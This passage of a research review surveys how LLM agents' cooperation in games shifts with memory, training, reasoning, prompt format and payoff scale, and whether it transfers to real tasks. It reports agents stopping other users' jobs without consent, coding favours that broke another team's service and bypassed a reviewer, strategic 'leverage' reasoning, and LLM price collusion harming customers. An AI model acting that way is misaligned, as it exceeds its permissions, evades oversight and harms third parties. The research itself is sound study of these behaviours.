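| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 50% | 4% |
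| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 71% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 40% | 35% |

How far cooperation falls depends on both the model and the game. Memory made no apparent difference to GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the public goods game the model almost stopped contributing. Testing it only in the prisoner's dilemma would have missed the effect of memory.

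A fall like this can happen without the agent becoming less cooperative, because the same rule can produce different cooperation rates depending on how many past rounds the agent sees. Suppose an agent defects whenever it can see a past defection by its partner. If the partner defects once by mistake and otherwise always cooperates, the agent defects for two rounds if it sees the last two rounds, and for 80 if it sees the last 80.

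Some of the stronger evidence on the cause comes from a three-player public goods game in which Liu and colleagues let one copy of GPT-OSS-20B see two rounds of history and the other two see 80. The copy with the short history cooperated 33 percentage points more often. All three were in the same game, so the difference must come from how much history each could see.

The researchers also kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested this way, so a long prompt is not enough to make it fall. However, any player who reciprocates would cooperate more after reading a more cooperative history, so this test can't show that the models were overreacting to old defections.

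The evidence that a particular way of reasoning causes the fall in cooperation is weaker. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about the long term, but cooperating gives an agent more reason to write about it. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the examples. But 98% of the examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Its cooperation also rose when it could see only two rounds.

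### How developers trained the model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it on demonstrations of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and usually train it again to produce answers that people prefer or that earn a reward. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu and colleagues tested whether these later stages, known together as post-training, change cooperation. They compared 21 saved models, one from each of the three stages for seven families of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

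Copies of each version played seven games with 84 payoff settings between them. Each repeated game lasted 200 rounds, although the models knew only that another round would follow with 99% probability. They could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. The next table shows how going from two visible rounds to 40 changed cooperation, averaged over the six games with two choices:

| Stage | Average change | Families in which cooperation fell |
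|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the difference was already present after the demonstrations. The further drop of 2.8 points could be due to chance, given the variation between families.

The trained versions also cooperated less overall and responded more to the payoffs. The next table gives average cooperation with 40 visible rounds, at the most and least favourable of the four payoff values tested in each game. In the common-pool game, cooperating means taking less from a shared resource. In the assurance game, a joint project produces a benefit only if enough players join.

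| Game | Base model | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% to 57% | 43% to 34% | 42% to 31% |
| Common pool | 68% to 66% | 31% to 27% | 24% to 20% |
| Donation game | 54% to 54% | 16% to 13% | 12% to 9% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 81% to 70% | 52% to 42% | 46% to 34% |
| Assurance | 87% to 87% | 81% to 75% | 85% to 76% |

In the public goods game, the net cost of contributing a unit rose from 0.2 to 0.6. The donation game kept the cost constant and lowered the benefit, so the cost rose from 42% to 91% of the other two players' combined gain. The trained versions' cooperation hardly changed in the donation game, so the evidence for a steeper response to cost comes mainly from the public goods game.

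A base model that cooperates 54% of the time whatever its partners stand to gain may be choosing almost at random, so these numbers don't show that base models are generous. Post-training may have taught the models to take the payoffs and their partners' moves into account. But the trained versions earned fewer points than the base models in the public goods and donation games, even though they were supposed to maximize their long-run points.

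When copies play each other, each version also creates its own history, so a small difference between versions can grow. Liu and colleagues removed this effect by giving different versions the same past records and asking for one decision. They used two kinds of record:

- In the first test, they wrote the records themselves. They told the models either that this was the last round, or that another was 99% likely and they should maximize long-run points. Averaged over all three stages, the second instruction raised restraint in the common-pool game from 44% to 59%. In the public goods game, contributions stayed at about 73%, even though contributing in a known last round can only lower a player's score.
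- In the second test, they took records from actual public goods games and either showed or hid them. When another round was likely, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after demonstrations and by 22 after preferences or rewards. When the round was the last, the falls were 16 and 12 points.

No rounds follow the last one, so a record of past behaviour cannot help a player predict how others will respond later. The trained models seem to have been reacting to past behaviour for its own sake, although the effect varied widely between model families. Hiding the record also shortened the prompt, so the second test separates the effects of content and length less cleanly than replacing the histories did.

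Further training can make a model look more cooperative in one test and less cooperative in another. In single decisions on the public goods game, versions trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 points more often than those trained only on demonstrations. In repeated play, they contributed 0.8 points less often. The type of later training matters too. In one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late stage of training on following instructions raised cooperation again, but seeing a longer history still reduced the model's cooperation more than it reduced the base version's.

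### Whether the model reasons before it answers

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. One of them, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), asked models for 100 single decisions in each game. The public goods game had four players and doubled each contribution, so giving one unit cost the giver 0.5 and gave the others 1.5 in total, the same ratio as c = 1 in the running example.

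| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers also made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in steps. Its cooperation fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with fifteen. But GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in an example from the paper the last one was to ensure self-interest, so part of the fall may come from a goal the steps introduced.

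*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player had 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without this option. The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. For o3-mini, contributions rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, which is the opposite of what the paper's main result, that reasoning models contribute less, suggests. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run.

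The models also faced different costs of contributing in this game because they divided themselves between the groups differently. Each group multiplied its contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its own members, so contributing a token cost a player 0.77 in a group of seven but 0.2 in a group of two. A player alone in a group made a profit by contributing.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer results are mixed:

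- *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found R1 more cooperative than V3, and almost no difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking.
- In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded to their partner's strategy more strongly than models without reasoning did.
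- *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with cooperation rising in between. More reasoning brought the models' choices closer to the game-theoretic prediction.
- In a game of pure coordination, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more reasoning hurt two smaller models and helped three frontier ones.

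These results fit the idea that reasoning makes a model follow its incentives more closely, at least when its goal is to earn points for itself. In a single round, that means defecting, as nearly all the newer models tested by Tewolde and colleagues did. In a long repeated game, it should mean cooperating with a partner who reciprocates, but models that reason do not always do this. *The Memory Curse* reports that, with 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately and 6.9% when it reasoned first. This was the game in which reasoning lowered the model's cooperation most.

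Incentives cannot explain every refusal to help either. In the simulated workplace where sending information was free, Yadav and colleagues found 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" in o3's private reasoning, even though every copy had instructions to maximize the group's revenue.

### How the prompt presents the game

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested prompt changes that most researchers would regard as trivial. Models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, 30 times in each condition. The researchers described the player as strategic and intent on maximizing its payoff, using a paragraph, a list or a table. Separately, they varied how they described the game and how they presented its history. One description of the game called the two actions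 cooperating fairly and exploiting.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives the largest difference that each kind of change made to cooperation between two copies of a model:

| Model | Format of the player's description | Description of the game | Form of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 points | 19 points | 6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 points | 3 points | 3 points* |
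| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 points | 9 points* | 14 points* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 points | 9 points | 1 point* |

*Not statistically significant.

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its moves when the description was a paragraph and in 23% when it was a list. Someone who tested only the paragraph version would conclude that the model almost always cooperates.

Part of this effect arises because the model was playing a copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 played four fixed programs instead, the same format change shifted its cooperation by 27 points on average. With copies, both players receive the new wording, and each then reacts to the other's changed behaviour. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. Fixed partners therefore give steadier measurements for most of these models, but they can hide how much the wording would matter if many copies of a model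 played each other.

Wording can also change the measured cooperation rate by changing how often the scoring program fails to read a reply. Ye and colleagues counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. A format that a model often fails to follow would then lower its measured cooperation rate even if its choices stayed the same, so a report should give the share of unreadable replies in each condition.

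### The size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change c/b, the equilibria or p*, so an agent whose only goal is to earn points should play the same way. Han and colleagues tested this by multiplying the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Five models each played copies of themselves in five languages, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games. Each player's prompt also described the player as cooperative or selfish.

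| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 64 points |

The difference averaged only 15 points across the five models, because some cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others cooperated less. Cooperation changed most among the small factors, where many payoffs are decimals. The experiment doesn't show whether the models responded to the size of the numbers or to how they were written. The running example has both decimal and whole-number payoffs, so an experimenter should repeat it with every payoff multiplied by ten.

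Strangely, when no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it used the other character description. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but misreading the payoffs would produce this pattern. The payoffs were penalties, which players should keep low. If a model read them as gains, cooperating would appear to earn it more whatever its partner did, so a selfish model would cooperate. Asking the models which outcome was best for them would test this explanation.

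The language of the prompt changed both how much the models cooperated and how strongly they responded to the scale. No language was the most cooperative for every model. Some of the differences may come from an inconsistency in the Arabic and Chinese versions, which listed penalties and then asked the player to maximize a reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared English with Vietnamese in a public goods game. Cooperation tended to start higher in English and to drop faster in Vietnamese, but it generally rose with the multiplier in both languages. The direction of a response can therefore be the same across languages even when the cooperation rate differs.

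### Famous games and neutral labels

A language model's training text includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may answer from memory instead of working out what the payoffs imply. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap between recall and reasoning can be, using games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A model that recognized well-known games found an acceptable solution to only 34% of unnamed games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

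Neutral labels are the usual way to make a model less likely to recognize a game. In tests by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, they ended the near-constant cooperation of the three larger models. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, went from cooperating 2% of the time in the named game to 100% when the researchers kept the action names but presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. Disguising a famous game can therefore raise or lower cooperation, so the result with neutral labels is not necessarily the true one.

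A model can also prefer one neutral label over another. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 match the running example at c = 1. Cooperating was always called blue, and blue always came first in the prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue in every round, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. It may have been cooperating, or it may have preferred blue or the first option. Swapping the colours in half the games, and reversing the order of the options in half of each resulting group, would separate these explanations.

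If cooperation disappears with neutral labels, the model may have been relying on the word "cooperate", or it may be unable to work out the unnamed game. Asking it about the payoffs with the same neutral labels helps distinguish these explanations.

### A minimum set of checks

For a language model in the running example, the following versions cover the features that have had large effects:

| Feature | Versions to run |
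|---|---|
| Visible history | The last two rounds; every round |
| Reasoning | The lowest setting; the highest setting |
| Action labels | Two neutral pairs, each assigned both ways round |
| Format of the prompt | Paragraph; list; table |
| Size of the payoffs | Multiplied by 1, 10 and 100 |

Testing every combination of features would take 144 set-ups, while changing one feature at a time from a standard version takes only ten. With five costs of cooperating and 30 games at each, that is 1,500 games instead of 21,600. Changing one feature at a time misses effects that appear only in combination, as when the size of the payoffs reversed the effect of calling a model selfish. Adding one set-up that combines the most influential changes is a partial safeguard and takes only 150 more games.

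Games with δ = 0.75 are usually too short for a long history to build up, so studies of long interactions should repeat the memory check with a higher δ. Claims about several languages require tests in each one. Claims about language models in general require tests of models from several developers, because cooperation rates differ widely between them. Measuring the effect of training requires comparing versions of a model from before and after it.

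Ye and colleagues recommend writing down the claim, and how much change it can tolerate, before seeing any results. They also separate changes that alter the situation from changes that should make no difference, and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. Suppose an agent's switch point is 1.5 in the standard version, and the experimenter has decided in advance to tolerate a shift of one step in either direction, to 1 or 2. The report would then depend on what happens in the other versions:

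- If the switch point stays between 1 and 2 in all of them, the experimenter can report 1.5 and list the features that were varied.
- If it falls to 0.5 when the agent sees every round, the experimenter should report both values with their history lengths. Agents in use really do differ in how much they can see, so each value is correct for its own conditions.
- If it falls to 0.5 when the prompt is a list, the experimenter should report a range of 0.5 to 1.5 and not treat either end as a property of the agent. An average of the two would describe neither version, and a ranking of this agent against others could depend on the format.
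- If there are too few games to tell whether the shift is larger than one step, the result is inconclusive.

A result can change between conditions even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. With 30 games in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 75-point drop ran from 62 to 88 points. If other results are as variable, 30 games per condition are enough to detect an effect that large but far too few to rule out one of 10 points.

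## What the result says about behaviour outside the game

Even if an agent cooperates at the same rate when a game is reworded, that rate may hold only for games. Suppose the agent reliably gives up 1.5 points so that its partner gains 3. Someone who plans to use it at work wants to know whether it will also share computing time, fix a colleague's bug or give up a slot in a calendar. Helping at work also involves losses and gains, but nobody lists them in a table, and the agent has to notice that someone needs help before it can decide whether to give it.

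### Whether game scores predict teamwork

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, directly tested whether models' behaviour in games predicts how well they work in teams. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, then formed teams from copies of each model. Four teams, one after another, each analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report, and all the text they read and wrote counted against one shared budget. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

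The next table shows how the report scores changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each game behaviour, after adjusting for model size and three ability benchmarks. It leaves out the sixth game, which had a group target like the one in Huynh and colleagues' experiment and showed only tiny effects.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to the group in a public goods game | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
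| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Taking from a common pool | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 (uncertain) |
| Taking from a common pool when players can punish | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Taking resources for team production | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

The game scores have some predictive value, but they are not evidence that cooperative models work better together. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The two common-pool rows describe almost the same behaviour but have opposite signs for accuracy and quality, which often happens when a regression includes two closely related predictors. The 3,473 observations come from only 41 models, and the regression has no separate term for each model, so its margins of error are probably too small. Kumar and colleagues call the results a predictive association,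 not a causal effect.

Only the last behaviour is related to all three scores in the same direction, and it is not clearly selfish. In that game, a player pays for every unit it takes, and production fails if the players take too little. Under the game's formula, the groups succeed if each player takes 6 units and fail if each takes 5. A high score may therefore mean that a model wastes shared resources or that it pays its share of the cost.

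### A cost curve measured in turns

Experimenters can also vary how much an agent gives up by helping in a realistic task. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, had two copies of GPT-6 Luna work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each earned points only for its own tests and could edit only the files it owned. One agent, the requester, needed changes to files the other owned. A reviewer normally made such changes, but stopped responding after the first two tasks. The owner could then make the change itself, which the researchers call a favour. The roles never changed, so the requester could not return it.

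The researchers limited how many turns the owner had for each task. A turn is one response from the model, however many tools it uses. Each condition had 20 runs with ten scored tasks.

| Owner's turns | Instruction to help | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

The first three rows show roughly how the favour rate changes with the cost of helping. An owner with turns to spare gives up almost nothing by helping, while an owner with four turns risks its own points. The requester gains the same amount in each case, so reducing the owner's turn budget is like raising the cost c while holding the benefit b fixed. Linear interpolation between the two larger budgets suggests that the favour rate falls below half when the owner has about nine turns. Because the requester can't return a favour, the interaction is closer to the single-round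 donation game than to the repeated one.

Unlike c, a turn has no fixed value in points. Owners with four turns still succeeded at 98% of their own tasks, so they may have been able to spare some turns to help. Comparing owners' scores on tasks with and without a favour, at the same budget, would show how much a favour lowers their scores.

The last row rules out the explanation that four turns were too few to do both jobs. It doesn't show that the uninstructed owners considered helping and decided against it. The instruction told owners to finish their own task first and to look for requests in the team channel, including those addressed to the reviewer. It also told them they could do both jobs in one response. Without this advice, an owner may never have looked for a request or thought of combining the work. A condition that gave the same practical advice but left out the instruction to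 help would separate these possibilities. The 87% measures how well the model follows instructions, and is weak evidence about how much weight it gives to the requester's points.

Choudhury and colleagues also compared four models in these synthetic repositories and in real open-source ones, with the normal turn limit:

| Model | Favours in synthetic repositories | Favours in real repositories |
|---|---|---|
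| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 89% |

Claude did the fewest favours of any model in one coding task and the most in the other. One reason may be that owners in the real repositories could approve a change the requester had already written, which takes less work than editing the file. Small details also matter, as they do in games. GPT-6 Luna's rate in the synthetic repositories rose from 65% to 86% when its test results showed a different line of the error message. If the ranking of models changes this much between two coding tasks, a ranking from the donation game is unlikely to hold for both.

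### One agent for everyone or one for each user

People increasingly send their own agents to deal with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured what a group loses when each user has a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, each with too little of a resource to satisfy everyone. They compared a single agent serving all the users with separate agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

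| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
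| A group food order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the rate of separate agents | – |

These gaps could reflect the kind of loss that mutual defection causes, or a lack of shared information. A single agent serves everybody's interests and has everybody's information, so a team could do worse because each agent favours its own user or because no agent knows enough.

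The experiments on fixing the problem suggest that selfishness explains only part of it, because teams improved without any agent being rewarded for another user's gain. In the clinic, Opus 5's teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent, when agents were told to book urgent patients instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. In the computing setting, teams improved when an extra agent with no jobs of its own directed the others. In the group orders, many agents checked out before reading a message about the special request. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed episodes, 46% succeeded without any change, compared with 73% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

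Messages did not always help. In the computing setting, teams that could not communicate achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, Opus 5's teams did better without direct messages, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 70% in matched episodes with messages.

Some failures resemble the volunteer's dilemma. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5's agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that would readily accept the cost c of cooperating in a two-player game might do nothing here because nobody has told it who should set priorities.

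Episodes in which agents acted uncooperatively, by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per episode, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Stopping a less important job can free the budget for a more important one, even though the user who loses the job has good reason to object.

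### When cooperation harms a third party

The donation game has two players, and every cooperative move raises their combined payoff. Outside the game, cooperation between two agents may harm other people. The best-known case is two sellers competing on price. Each can gain customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. A seller that keeps its price high is cooperating with its rival, and customers pay more as a result.

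In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learners setting prices in a simulated market consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. This is reciprocity with forgiveness, which would count in an agent's favour in most cooperation experiments.

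Suppose two sellers play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where cooperating means keeping the price high. Each time a seller keeps the price high, the customers also lose 3 points.

| | Seller A | Seller B | Customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep prices high | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Only A keeps its price high | −1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Both undercut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sellers' columns are the same as before, so their incentives, the equilibria and the cooperation rate don't change. But mutual cooperation is now the worst outcome instead of the best. This happens whenever each cooperative move lowers outsiders' total payoff by more than b − c, which is 2 points here. High prices normally meet this condition, because customers pay for the sellers' extra profit and some of them also stop buying.

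The meaning of a refusal to cooperate also changes. If a seller gives its rival's points a weight a and the customers' points a weight w, it keeps its price high in a single round only if 3a − 3w is greater than 1. A seller that weights everybody's points equally therefore always undercuts its rival, which would look selfish in a payoff table that shows only the two sellers.

Later work shows that high prices depend on the market and on how firms set up their algorithms. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 combinations, and 25 pairs ended near the competitive price. One exception shows that prices can stay high without retaliation. Two copies of UCB, a simple algorithm that learns only from its own profits,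 kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling.

Copies of a language model kept prices high when they saw the full record of both sellers' prices and named one price each period. In the same market, copies moved towards the competitive price when they received a summary and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 periods. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

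Some evidence also comes from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues, whose proof about Q-learners came up earlier, cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised profit margins only if several competitors used them. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists other field studies, including one of US apartment rents.

Breaking an agreement can help people outside it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three language models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so its defection against the other sellers meant that its customers paid less.

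Some of the favours in Choudhury and colleagues' repositories also harmed third parties. In half of the main experiment's tasks, the obvious change broke an absent team's service, although a safe alternative existed. Across the four models, 44% of the favours on these tasks broke that service. For Claude the share was at most 1.4%, so an agent can help a colleague without harming others. Every favour also bypassed the reviewer, whose job was to catch such damage.

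In a further experiment with GPT-6 Luna, the researchers told the agents after each task which edit had broken another team's tests. The share of favours that were harmful fell from 44% to 21%, while the favour rate rose from 78% to 87%. Reporting the two numbers separately shows that the agents became both more helpful and safer. Instructing the agents to edit only what their own tasks required eliminated all favours, including the harmless ones.

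### When the partner is a person

People may not cooperate with an agent, even if it cooperates with copies of itself. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with another person or an AI agent. People trusted the AI agents to cooperate but cooperated less with them than with other people, so mistrust doesn't explain the difference. *Playing Against the Machine* reports that the same work also showed people felt less guilt about exploiting an AI, and notes that the effect is clearest in single-round games without communication.

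In the paper's own experiment, 234 people played repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.8, most of them against GPT-5.2. With the payoffs used, cooperating gives the higher expected payoff if the partner is at least 27% likely to play grim trigger, so cooperation was risk dominant. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games. Yet without any chat, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds, and when cooperation broke down, the person was almost always the first to defect.

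One chat before each game raised people's cooperation to 84%. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, although this difference was borderline and had faded by the last three games. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't establish whether they would have cooperated more than 49% of the time. The disadvantage machines face evidently depends on the conditions, and conversation may remove it.

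Self-play scores don't measure how an agent does with partners that behave differently from it. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each score 100% when paired with a copy. In the running example with c = 1, always cooperate earns 2 points a round with a copy but only 0.5 with a partner who cooperates half the time. A developer who chose agents by their self-play scores would have no reason to prefer one that people find harder to exploit.

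People may cooperate less with AI agents than with each other even when the agents are more willing to cooperate. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as much as they did with each other, even though these agents sometimes broke promises made before the game.

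Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games like these, researchers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of partners. For an agent that will work with people, that population has to include people, or at least programs that play the strategies people use.

### What small games still offer

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) raises the usual worry that results from economic games may not apply elsewhere, but defends the games as abstractions that people can quickly understand. Their simplicity also helps the experimenter, who knows in the donation game that cooperating costs exactly c, that both players have the same information, and that at δ = 0.75 selfish players have no equilibrium that includes cooperation if c is above 2.25. None of the realistic tasks above has a known limit of this kind. A team that fails in the clinic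 may be selfish, badly informed or unsure who should act, and Paliskara and colleagues needed many additional experiments to separate these explanations.

Small games also take less time and computation. Kumar and colleagues needed about 1.5 minutes to run all six games once with a typical model, and 10.4 minutes for a single science project. A team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, to run 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once. Cost curves for several agents, with hundreds of separate games at each cost, are practical only in a game as small as the donation game.

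The third advantage is that researchers can compare an agent with the thousands of people in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, under the same payoffs and continuation probability. *Playing Against the Machine* describes one such comparison, in which Q-learners cooperated less than people when cooperating was risky. No comparable record exists for agents that share a code repository.

The two kinds of experiment can be combined. Suppose a favour in a shared repository lets the requester pass tests worth 30 points. Charging the owner 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 points would give the same five cost-to-benefit ratios as the running example. If an agent's switch point in a single-round donation game is 1.5, it should keep doing favours at a charge of 15 points and stop at 20. The owner needs enough turns to help at every charge, the requester must be unable to repay the owner, and the favour must not harm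 anyone else. If agents with different switch points each stopped at the charge predicted from their play in the game, that would be good evidence of transfer. Researchers could then train one copy of an agent to accept higher costs in the donation game and see whether it also accepted higher charges in the repository.
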